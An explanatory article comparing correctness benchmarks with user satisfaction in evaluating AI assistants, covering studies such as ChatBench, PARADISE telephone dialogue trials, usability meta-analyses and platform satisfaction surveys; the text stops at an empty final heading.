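# Correctness scores and user satisfaction in the evaluation of AI assistants

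## What correctness scores and satisfaction ratings measure

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks for a person in ordinary spoken or typed language. Most assistants today run on a large language model, a system that learns to continue a conversation by training on a very large body of text. Developers and researchers compare assistants mainly by giving them tasks with a known right outcome and counting the successes, or by finding out what users thought of them. The two methods can rank the same assistants differently because users judge more than correctness. For example, users may dislike an assistant that is right but slow, or like one that is wrong but sounds pleasant and confident.

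### Scoring correctness and task completion

A correctness benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known right answers or checkable end states, and an assistant's score is the share it gets right. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The tester compares the model's choices with an answer key.

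A model's correctness score depends partly on how the tester has it answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same high-school mathematics questions from MMLU in two ways. The model got 49% right when it saw five example questions and then had to reply with a single letter. It got 85% right when it could write freely and a second copy of the model picked out the chosen option from the text. Presumably the single-letter format left no room to work the problem out.

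Multiple choice does not suit an assistant that acts for its user, for example by changing an order, so testers measure task completion instead. They check whether the user's goal was reached by looking at the actual outcome, not anyone's impression of it. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test, a language model plays the customer, and the assistant has a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a shop's or airline's records. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. If the customer wanted to exchange a lamp, the records must show that exchange and no other change. *Counsel* (2026) describes a further check on whether the assistant told the customer what it had to, such as the price, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks leave such checks out of the main score. For those tasks, the score is a single pass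 or fail on the end state, so an assistant that needed thirty turns and irritated the customer gets the same mark as one that needed four.

### Collecting satisfaction

User satisfaction is the overall rating, vote or reaction that a user gives to an interaction or a product. The simplest way to collect it is to ask for a rating, usually from 1 to 5, at the end of a conversation. Researchers who also ask about specific qualities, such as speed or naturalness, can estimate how much each contributes to the overall rating. Other evaluators show a user two answers from unnamed models and ask which is better, as the public website Chatbot Arena does. Many products put like and dislike buttons under each reply.

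Asking users how satisfied they are interrupts them, so researchers also infer satisfaction from behaviour. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted users' follow-up messages in chat logs into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong without correcting it, saying it is wrong and correcting it, and asking for missing information. In the 109 conversations they labelled turn by turn, praise and complaints made up more than half of users' later messages. Praise was rare, and some of it came from users pleased that a model had not refused an improper request.

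Satisfaction is hard to infer from users' behaviour. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' wording alone, in English conversations where users had reported it for 17.8% of the labelled messages. Random flagging would score 17.8% on their measure of detection, and their best models scored up to 15 points more, which still left much of the dissatisfaction undetected. Usage counts can also mislead. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) looks back on trials with older adults that treated frequent use as success. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy, and had high counts because they kept repeating failed requests.

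An outsider cannot easily rate a conversation as its user would. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers 5,000 conversations with an assistant for cooking and household repairs, each rated by its user. Three annotators rated transcripts on the same scale, from the user's point of view. They agreed well with one another (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly with the users (0.24).

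Many evaluations now replace the annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, but this has its own problems. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without a user's complaint. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint removed the error, and the stronger of their two models wrote both revisions, the judge preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, little better than chance. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) found that quality scores for the AI summaries above search results also generally correlate only weakly with the satisfaction users report.

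### Accuracy as a part of usability

The standard definition of usability includes accuracy, so it does not support the wording "accuracy versus usability", which people often use to contrast correctness scores with satisfaction ratings. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), international standard 9241-11, defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context of use. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials used in relation to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet that user's needs and expectations.

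Accuracy is therefore one part of usability, and people who contrast correctness with usability are contrasting it with the other parts. In the ISO definition, accuracy refers to how accurately users achieve their goals, and usability is an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. A benchmark that tests a model with no user present does not measure effectiveness in this sense.

### The model alone, the person with the model, and the rating

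This section distinguishes what the model gets right alone, what a person achieves with it, and how that person rates it. Chang and colleagues measured how much the first two can differ. They had participants answer 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement, some unaided and most with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or a much smaller model from Meta, Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned ten cents for each right answer and could phrase their messages as they liked, but could not copy and paste the question. The dataset holds 7,336 of these conversations. The table gives the share of right answers when each model worked alone, answering in free text, and when participants went straight to it for help.

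| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Tested alone, GPT-4o led by an average of 25 percentage points. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points, and to 5 among participants who tried each question on their own before using the chatbot. Across individual questions, a model's accuracy alone was a poor predictor of the accuracy of the people using it, with a correlation of about 0.45. Noise explains some of this weakness, because only a few people answered each question, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have left a correlation of 0.88 or higher.

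The transcripts explain much of the gap. Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark, with the user asking the question nearly word for word and submitting the model's answer. When participants using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always got right alone, the model had given them the right answer in only 36% of conversations. Often the user had asked a related but vaguer question, or left out a number the problem needed. The ban on pasting probably widened the gap somewhat, because a user who pastes the whole question recreates the benchmark. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle vague questions better.

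A medical experiment found a much larger gap. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than a control group that used search engines or their own knowledge. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Simulated users scored higher than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results, which is a reason for caution with any finding based on simulated users.

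Neither experiment compared these results with a satisfaction rating. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) compares seven code-writing models separately by their benchmark scores, the productivity of programmers working with them, and the programmers' preferences.

### Why satisfaction can part from correctness

There are four possible reasons, and more than one may apply in the same case.

Users may not see the errors. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports on 194 rated conversations in which those without any failure averaged 4.54 out of 5. Conversations where the model misread the request averaged 2.80, but those with factual errors still averaged 3.57, probably because users had noticed the errors only in part. There were just seven of these, so the figure is suggestive at best. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, shows the effect of checking. The simulated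 users judged 56% of 800 failed tasks done when the agent handed them over, and 27% once they had looked at the state of the website. (Some of the 56% were cases where the agent had rightly stopped at the user's request.)

Or users may know whether the answer is right but care more about something else. For example, a student who wants a hint may dislike a complete and correct solution. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which also used simulated users, 43.8% of the 4,594 conversations that passed the task check left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. A quality's weight is how much overall satisfaction changes when that quality changes and the others stay fixed. If correctness has a small weight, a large gain in correctness raises satisfaction only a little.

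The test tasks may also differ from what people want done. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used a survey of Danish workers and about four million requests to Anthropic's Claude to identify six common uses: summarizing, technical help, reviewing a user's work, organizing data, generating text and finding information. Among the benchmarks that model developers usually report, they found one good enough for comparing models for only four of the six uses. An assistant could get much better at reviewing a cover letter without any change in its published scores.

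Finally, the leading systems may be so close in correctness that user satisfaction depends on other qualities. An assistant that is right 96% of the time makes only one more mistake per hundred answers than one that is right 97% of the time, while a difference in tone or length shows in every reply. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) offers this as an explanation for its finding that users were about equally satisfied with the top three chat platforms.

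We can partly test these explanations because they predict different results. If users are missing errors, their ratings should fall once someone points the errors out, but if they care more about other things than correctness, their ratings should barely change. If the two measures disagree because of the choice of tasks, testing assistants on people's real tasks should make the measures agree more closely. Adding some much weaker assistants should do the same if the leading assistants were too similar.

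### Divergence and tradeoff

A divergence is a case in which correctness and satisfaction rank assistants or conversations differently. A tradeoff is a stronger relationship, in which a change that raises one measure lowers the other. If users prefer assistant B although assistant A is right more often, the measures diverge, but B's developer may be able to fix its mistakes without making it less appealing. To show a tradeoff, a researcher has to change one property of an assistant, hold the rest fixed and measure both outcomes, preferably in the same conversations. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) measured accuracy and users' opinions in different tasks, so it cannot directly show whether people prefer less accurate answers.

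### Agreement across models and across conversations

Researchers usually express agreement between two measures as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise together in a straight line). For pairs of scores *x* and *y* with averages x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result depends heavily on what counts as a pair. In this invented example, three assistants each hold four conversations of ten questions, and the user rates each conversation from 1 to 5.

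| Assistant | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Conversation 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 right, rated 1 | 8 right, rated 3 | 2 right, rated 1 | 2 right, rated 3 | 5 right, rated 2 |
| B | 9 right, rated 2 | 9 right, rated 4 | 3 right, rated 2 | 3 right, rated 4 | 6 right, rated 3 |
| C | 10 right, rated 3 | 10 right, rated 5 | 4 right, rated 3 | 4 right, rated 5 | 7 right, rated 4 |

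Across the three averages, satisfaction rises by one point with each extra right answer, so the model-level correlation, *r*, is 1. Across the twelve single conversations, the numerator of the formula is 8 and the denominator is about 48, so the conversation-level correlation is only 0.17. Within any one assistant, the correlation is exactly zero. For example, A's users were no happier with eight right answers than with two.

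Both numbers are correct. The model-level figure is useful for choosing between assistants, although three assistants are far too few to rely on. Someone who wants to find the conversations that went badly needs the conversation-level figure, and here correctness would be almost no help. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives another variant for cases where every model answers the same prompts, which is to correlate the models' scores on each prompt separately and then average the correlations over the prompts.

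Averaging scores across conversations tends to raise a correlation because the random variation in single conversations cancels out. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters and LLM judges scored the same 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation between their scores on single samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Averaging the scores for each of the 25 models raised the agreement substantially.

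Older research on software raises the same issue. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, collected the raw data of 73 studies and computed correlations at the finest level each allowed, often single users on single tasks. Effectiveness and satisfaction correlated at only 0.164, although the relation was positive in 86% of the studies that measured both. An earlier review by Nielsen and Levy had compared whole interfaces and found that in about three-quarters of cases users preferred the one they performed better with. The difference in level may partly explain the apparent conflict. How researchers ask about satisfaction seems to matter too. Hornbæk and Law mention a study that found a correlation of about 0.5 between satisfaction and task completion, and suggest that one reason was that the researchers asked after every task instead of once or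 twice per person. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) also argues against treating the measures as largely unrelated. Its factor analysis, a method that looks for a common source behind several measures, supports a single underlying usability with an objective and a subjective side.

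## Telephone dialogue systems: the first formula for what users weigh

A correlation does not show how much correctness users would give up for a quicker or easier conversation. Developers of telephone dialogue systems, which take callers' spoken requests for things like train times, faced this question in the 1990s. Danieli and Gerbino (1995) compared two train-timetable systems. One asked callers to confirm what it had heard. The other included what it had heard in its next question and left callers to object if it was wrong. The first system completed more enquiries, but its conversations were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino could not tell which difference mattered more.

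In 1997, *PARADISE* ("PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation") used this comparison to introduce a method for estimating the answer from users' own ratings. Walker, Litman and colleagues wrote the paper while working at the research laboratories of the telephone company AT&T.

### The formula

PARADISE predicts a caller's satisfaction by adding up task success and subtracting the costs of the conversation:

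Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, each cᵢ is a cost, α and the wᵢ are weights, and N puts task success and the costs on a common scale.

To calculate κ, evaluators write the task down as a list of details that the caller and the system have to exchange. For a train enquiry, these are the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. Each caller gets a scenario with known right values, and the evaluators compare them with the values exchanged by the end of the call. Then

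κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of details that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. If everything matches, κ is 1, and if the system does no better than chance, it is 0. The correction matters because some details are easier to get right than others. For example, a system that guesses between morning and evening will be right about half the time. In an illustration by Walker and colleagues, a system gets 79.5% of details right where chance would give 7.9%, so κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or about 0.78.

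Costs are things callers would want less of. Some measure efficiency, such as the length of the call or the number of turns. Others measure quality, such as the number of utterances spent clearing up misunderstandings. A mistake that the caller corrects does not lower κ, but it adds to these costs.

The function N converts each measure to a Z-score, (x − x̄) / σ, where x̄ is the average over all calls and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the calls spread around that average. A call one standard deviation longer than average scores 1 whether the evaluators measure its length in seconds or turns, so the weights of different measures can be compared.

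The weights come from multiple linear regression. People make calls and fill in a satisfaction questionnaire after each one, and the regression finds the weights that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. Evaluators then drop any measure without a statistically significant effect and run the regression again. They also report the percentage of the variance in satisfaction between calls that the formula explains. At 100%, the formula would predict every rating exactly, and at 0% it would do no better than guessing the average each time.

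### A more accurate system with a lower predicted rating

Suppose evaluators test two systems, Careful and Quick, on equal numbers of calls. Across all calls, κ averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and call length averages 5 minutes with a standard deviation of 3. The regression weights are 0.5 for κ and 0.6 for length.

| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Average κ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| N(κ) | (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.25 = 0.4 | (0.7 − 0.8) / 0.25 = −0.4 |
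| Average length | 6.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| N(length) | (6.5 − 5) / 3 = 0.5 | (3.5 − 5) / 3 = −0.5 |
| Predicted satisfaction | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.5 × (−0.4) − 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1 |

Careful is more accurate but has lower predicted satisfaction, because at these weights its lead of 0.2 in κ offsets only two extra minutes per call, and its calls take three minutes longer. If callers cared more about success and less about time, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Careful would score slightly higher on the same calls (0.04 against −0.04).

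### What the AT&T trials found

In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues applied the method to ELVIS, a system that read out email over the telephone. Twelve people made three calls each. Half used a version that led callers through short, fixed choices, and half used a more natural version that let them ask for what they wanted in full sentences. Callers took fewer turns with the natural version (15 on average, against 22), but it scored lower for understanding them (0.72, against 0.90).

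The regression gave understanding a weight of 0.63 and the number of turns a weight of −0.32, and together they explained 42% of the variance. The formula therefore scored the step-by-step version higher, although the natural version's predicted score improved as callers got used to it. Callers were more likely to find the natural version's pace too slow, even though it took fewer turns. Walker and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step version kept callers busier.

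Task success did not enter the ELVIS formula. Callers had completed the task in 33 of 36 calls, so success varied too little for the regression to link it to satisfaction. Callers may still have cared about getting the right message.

Success varied much more in a trial of TOOT, a train-timetable system. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan let some callers change how TOOT ran the conversation, for example by telling it to ask more specific questions. These callers found the right train more often than callers without the option (in 80% of calls, against 55%) and were more satisfied, averaging 31.6 against 26.7 on a scale from 8 to 40. The formula included understanding, measured task success and call length, and explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction.

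### The Communicator trials

The largest early tests came from Communicator, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which universities and companies built systems for planning trips by telephone. In 2000, recruited callers tried nine systems over a few days. In 2001, frequent travellers tried eight systems over six months. Each traveller used only one system, and many planned real trips. *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Walker, Passonneau and Boland) analysed the first trial, and *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) compared the two trials.

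| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 662 | 1,242 |
| Weight of task completion | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Weight of call length | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Weight of speech recognition | 0.17 (words right) | −0.17 (sentences wrong) |
| Weight of longer system turns | 0.12 (duration) | 0.41 (words) |
| Variance explained | 37% | 27% |

The 2001 formula also included two smaller terms, for callers and systems talking over each other and for the length of callers' turns.

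Completion had the largest weight in 2000, but call length overtook it in 2001. The positive weight for longer system turns is surprising, since one would expect callers to dislike listening to a machine at length. Walker and her co-authors suspected that long turns were a sign of progress, since a system that reads out flights has usually understood the request. They tested this on the 2000 data by replacing turn length with a measure of how much flight information the system gave. That measure did not predict satisfaction, so the finding remained unexplained. Regression weights only describe what was associated with satisfaction in a set of calls, so this one is not evidence that making the system wordier would please callers.

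Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues report in *DARPA Communicator* that callers in the 2001 trial rated system 6 significantly higher than system 3, although system 6 could not book cars or hotels. None of its calls ended with a flight, car and hotel all arranged, while 41% of system 3's did. The two systems failed to arrange anything at all about equally often, in 13% and 12% of calls. Callers may have preferred system 6 partly because system 3 misunderstood more sentences. But they also said that only 210 of their 694 real trips needed a car and hotel, so the completion score seems to have counted something that many users did not need.

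The two trials do not show whether callers' belief that they had finished the task predicted satisfaction better than a check of whether they had. In 2000, annotators checked each call by hand to see whether the caller had booked the assigned trip. In 2001, the completion measure relied on callers' reports of what they had needed and completed. The hand-checked measure got the larger weight, but the callers, tasks and systems had also changed, and no one compared the two measures on the same calls.

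The distinction matters because users can be wrong about how well they did. Hornbæk and Law found six studies of other software that recorded both how well people did and how well they thought they had done. The average correlation was 0.22, not significantly different from zero, and single studies ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. A formula that measures success by what users believe is therefore partly predicting one opinion from another.

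### Weak correlations in other software

In usability research outside telephone systems, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) found no correlation among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in data from one experiment and a selection of conference papers. They recommended measuring all three, and argued that any correlation should weaken as tasks become more complex.

In the later meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law, the link between effectiveness and satisfaction was the weakest of the three:

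| Pair of measures | Average correlation | Studies | Share of studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.247 | 54 | 87% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.196 | 45 | 81% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.164 | 39 | 86% |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one measure explains in the other, so on average effectiveness explained less than 3% of the variance in satisfaction. The interfaces people preferred were about 20% faster than the others and had error rates of about 13%, compared with 18%. Frøkjær and colleagues had expected task complexity to make a difference, but they detected none.

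Slower work correlated more strongly with mistakes along the way, such as opening the wrong menu (0.44), than with mistakes in the finished result (0.16). People usually have to stop and fix a mistake made along the way, but they can hand in a wrong result without losing any time.

PARADISE explained 27% to 55% of the variance, even though these correlations are so weak, partly because it combines several predictors. Another reason is that telephone systems of the period failed often, and in ways callers could hear. The questionnaires also overlapped with the predictors. Callers of ELVIS and TOOT rated whether the system understood them, and the researchers included that rating in the satisfaction total, which they then predicted from how well the system understood the callers. The Communicator questionnaire did not include this item, and its formulas explained less of the variance, although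 the trials differed in many other ways too.

### High marks for understanding, low marks for pace

A more recent study used the PARADISE questionnaire on an assistant with human understanding. Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan (2021), in *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues with a Virtual Assistant*, had 30 professional programmers write code using a software library they could ask about in a text chat. The programmers believed they were chatting with a program, but human experts were writing the replies. (Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, after the man behind the curtain.)

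The programmers rated the assistant about 4 out of 5 for how well it understood them and how easy it was to understand, but only about 2.8 for the pace of the conversation and the speed of replies. One wrote that the answers were usually direct but added, "The wait was a bit annoying though." Programmers were used to getting search results within seconds, which a person looking things up cannot match.

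These ratings show which qualities the programmers liked, but not how much each one mattered to them. Eberhart and colleagues did not run a regression, so slow replies may have hardly affected the programmers' overall opinion. They also did not relate the ratings to how many tasks each programmer completed, although completion varied a great deal. For example, everyone working with one of the two libraries attempted its third task, but only 21% succeeded. Individual programmers' average ratings ranged from 1.5 to 4.9, so a regression on 30 people would have been unreliable anyway.

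### Objections and replies

The formula adds its terms together, so a short, smooth call can make up for a failed task, which seems wrong for a caller who ends up on the wrong train. Walker and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they assumed success and costs contribute independently. They wrote that if later data contradicted this, researchers could transform the data or add terms that let the effect of one factor depend on another. Another option is decision trees, which sort calls into groups instead of adding up scores. On the 2000 Communicator data, trees reduced the prediction error by up to 48%, and the best linear formula explained 42% of the variance. But Walker and colleagues had not yet tested either kind of model on new calls, and more flexible models tend to look better on the data used to build them.

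A more serious problem is that the weights may not hold for other systems or users, though the list of factors that matter seems to carry over better. The weight of call length roughly tripled between the two Communicator trials, but the four strongest predictors of 2000 were again the strongest in 2001. Walker and her co-authors had warned from the start against generalizing from a single formula, and recommended repeating the analysis across many tasks to see which factors kept appearing. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which researchers fitted the formula on one AT&T system and used it to predict ratings of another. The formula worked much better for TOOT than for ANNIE, a system for voice dialling and messages. A formula fitted on novices also failed to predict the ratings of experienced users.

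Adding up survey answers also causes problems. The total gives a clear voice as much weight as willingness to use the system again, and it can hide real differences. ELVIS callers judged the two versions differently on pace and understanding, yet the totals did not differ significantly. However, several related questions usually give a steadier measure than one, and PARADISE also works with a single overall question. The quality of the questionnaire matters too. Hornbæk and Law found that standard questionnaires were more internally consistent than ones researchers had written for a single study, six of which fell below the usual minimum for consistency.

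*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) adds that users read the same survey question differently, and that having people rate live conversations is impractical. PARADISE partly avoids the second problem because evaluators need ratings only to find the weights. They can then predict satisfaction from call records, as long as the weights still fit the current users. According to the same review, researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods. Regressions on ratings of current voice assistants and on Chatbot Arena votes still use its central idea.

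Another way to avoid the assumptions of a weighted sum is to hold one factor fixed. *AURA* (2025) did this by having participants read pairs of conversations from the customer-service test τ-bench and choose the more satisfactory one. In the airline tasks, both assistants had a completion rate of 26%, and participants tended to prefer the one with better scores for how it handled the interaction. In the retail tasks, the interaction scores were equal but the completion rates were 15% and 36%, and completion strongly predicted which conversation participants preferred. Both factors evidently mattered, although the participants had no order or booking of their own at stake.

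## User surveys: does satisfaction follow benchmark rank?

The participants in AURA judged strangers' conversations, but surveys can ask people about the assistants they use themselves. Researchers can then check whether assistants with better scores have happier users. One survey reports near-perfect agreement between benchmark scores and users' opinions, while another found the three leading assistants about equally well liked. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys compared different things, and neither compared each assistant's correctness with its users' satisfaction.

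### Agreement across types of request

*A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes the User Reported Scenarios benchmark, for which 712 people in 23 countries contributed 1,846 requests they had made to chatbots. The participants labelled each request as one of six types: factual questions, professional problems, help with a text, advice, creative ideas or leisure. Ten models then answered 1,024 of the requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, using a reference answer with an assigned score of 8 as a guide.

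For these scores, GPT-4 had to consider not only correctness but also whether an answer met the user's needs and, for leisure requests, whether it was engaging. An answer with a fundamental factual error could score at most 2, but a harmless answer without serious errors could score as low as 3 if it was not what the user needed. We should therefore expect these scores to agree with users' opinions better than a benchmark that measures only correctness would.

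Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.95 from average satisfaction ratings and average GPT-4 scores for six types of request. They had 420 participants rate their satisfaction with chatbots for each type, from 1 to 5. Both averages were lower for advice, creative ideas and leisure. With only six pairs of averages, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99, however many people contributed to each average.

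Even if benchmark scores and satisfaction correlated perfectly across request types, we could not infer from that which assistant users prefer. In this invented example, each cell gives a benchmark score followed by users' satisfaction.

| | Facts | Advice | Leisure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 9, rated 4.0 | 8, rated 3.5 | 7, rated 3.0 | 8, rated 3.5 |
| Assistant B | 8, rated 4.5 | 7, rated 4.0 | 6, rated 3.5 | 7, rated 4.0 |
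| Average | 8.5, rated 4.25 | 7.5, rated 3.75 | 6.5, rated 3.25 | |

Across the three types, scores and satisfaction fall together in a straight line, so the correlation is 1. Yet users are happier with B, which scores lower on every type. The real correlation has a further problem, because about four-fifths of the conversations that participants submitted came from ChatGPT. Their satisfaction ratings therefore probably describe mostly ChatGPT, while the benchmark averages give all ten models equal weight.

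The correlation of 0.94 does come from comparing assistants. Five annotators read 400 pairs of answers, without knowing which models had written them, and chose the better answer in each pair. They could not decide on 50 pairs. Wang and colleagues used the other 350 to calculate a strength score for each model, which they compared with its benchmark score. With ten models, the confidence interval is about 0.76 to 0.99, so the agreement was clearly strong.

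But the models differed a lot in quality, with average scores from 6.29 to 8.15, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Three models in the middle scored 7.35, 7.33 and 7.31, and with only about eight usable comparisons per pair of models, the annotators' choices could not reliably separate them. Also, the annotators were judging answers to other people's requests rather than reporting satisfaction with an assistant they used.

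### Three platforms with nearly equal ratings

*Beyond Benchmarks* asked users about the products themselves, recruiting them in late 2025 through Reddit communities about AI and productivity and through professional networks. The survey received 388 responses, but the satisfaction results come from a second wave of 237 people, most of whom used AI chat daily. They rated each platform they had used in the past six months from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied). Each rating summed up months of use, whereas Tencent collected users' reactions to single replies for UXBench.

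| Platform | Ratings | Average satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50 to 4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60 to 3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51 to 4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31 to 3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14 to 3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72 to 3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39 to 3.52 |

Respondents also rated the importance of nine possible reasons for choosing a platform. The top reason for choosing ChatGPT was its interface. For Claude it was suitability for work tasks, closely followed by answer quality, for DeepSeek it was recommendations from other people, and for Grok it was content policy. When asked in an open question what frustrated them most, 22% of the 170 who answered mentioned made-up facts or sources, and 15% mentioned refusals and content filters. Fewer complained about forgotten context (10%), usage limits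 (9%), slow responses (8%) or wordiness (8%).

### Is there a capability threshold?

*Beyond Benchmarks* infers that the leading models have passed a threshold of capability, above which interface, response style, content policy and price may matter more to users than further gains on benchmarks. ChatGPT's users gave some support for this, rating the interface more important than answer quality (4.06 against 3.55). But Claude's users put answer quality first (3.80 against 3.47), and DeepSeek's users gave the interface only 3.00. Response style was not among the nine reasons, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the open answers.

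People's stated reasons for choosing a product also don't show how much each reason counted, and the paper did not estimate this. The most common complaint was still about accuracy, which suggests that users still care about it. However, as with task success in the ELVIS trial, accuracy may matter to users without affecting the comparison if the platforms are about equally accurate.

Users rated Claude higher than Gemini for technical tasks (4.00 versus 3.19), a statistically significant difference, but overall satisfaction with the two platforms did not differ significantly.

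Testing for a capability threshold would require benchmark scores for platforms on both sides of it, and the survey did not compare its ratings with any. Only Llama averaged below the middle of the scale, and the paper attributes its low ratings to the difficulty of running it and to third-party interfaces, not to the quality of the model. If this explanation is right, Llama's ratings are not evidence for a threshold.

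The survey was also too small to show that the top three were equal. If we treat the raters of Claude and ChatGPT as separate groups, the difference between the averages is 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.33 to 0.37. A survey of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about half a point, which is large given that most averages fell between 3.3 and 3.8. Under the survey's stricter standard, which adjusts for comparing 21 pairs of platforms, the true difference would have to be about 0.7 points for the same chance of detection. Even Llama, 0.85 points below Claude, did not differ significantly from any single platform by that standard.

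### Rating a product one has chosen

People usually keep using an assistant that suits them, which can make ratings more equal than the products are. Suppose 70 of 100 people mainly write code and would rate assistant A at 4 and B at 2, while the other 30 mainly write letters and would rate A at 2 and B at 4. If everyone rated both, A would average 3.4 and B 2.6. If people rated only the assistant they kept using, both would average 4.

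This effect was probably weaker in *Beyond Benchmarks*, because 82% of respondents used more than one platform. But its tests treated the ratings as if they came from separate people. Comparing each person's ratings of two platforms would have made better use of the data and ensured that the same people judged both.

Satisfaction also seems to depend on which tool people used first. Respondents whose first AI chat tool was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, while those who had started elsewhere gave it 2.82. The authors suggest that people judge later tools against their first. Alternatively, many who started elsewhere may already have preferred another tool and used ChatGPT only as a backup.

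The choice of whom to survey can change the results even more. *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here’s Why)* (Harvey, 2026) reported that 46% of 3,143 voters in an AI newsletter's poll used Claude most and 25% used ChatGPT most. Two months later, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* and weighted the answers to match the country's AI users by age and education. In that survey, 7% used Claude as their main assistant and 58% used ChatGPT. The Reddit users in *Beyond Benchmarks* were probably unusual as well. A quarter of them used Claude, while Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 6% of all American adults did, although those adults included people who use no chatbot.

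Zou reduced the problem by comparing two platforms only among people who had ranked both for trustworthiness. In these comparisons, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT and 66% placed it above Gemini. Zou also found that 76% of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Zou concluded that users come to trust Claude through experience. But people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it, and trust is only one part of satisfaction.

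### The YouGov survey of 2026

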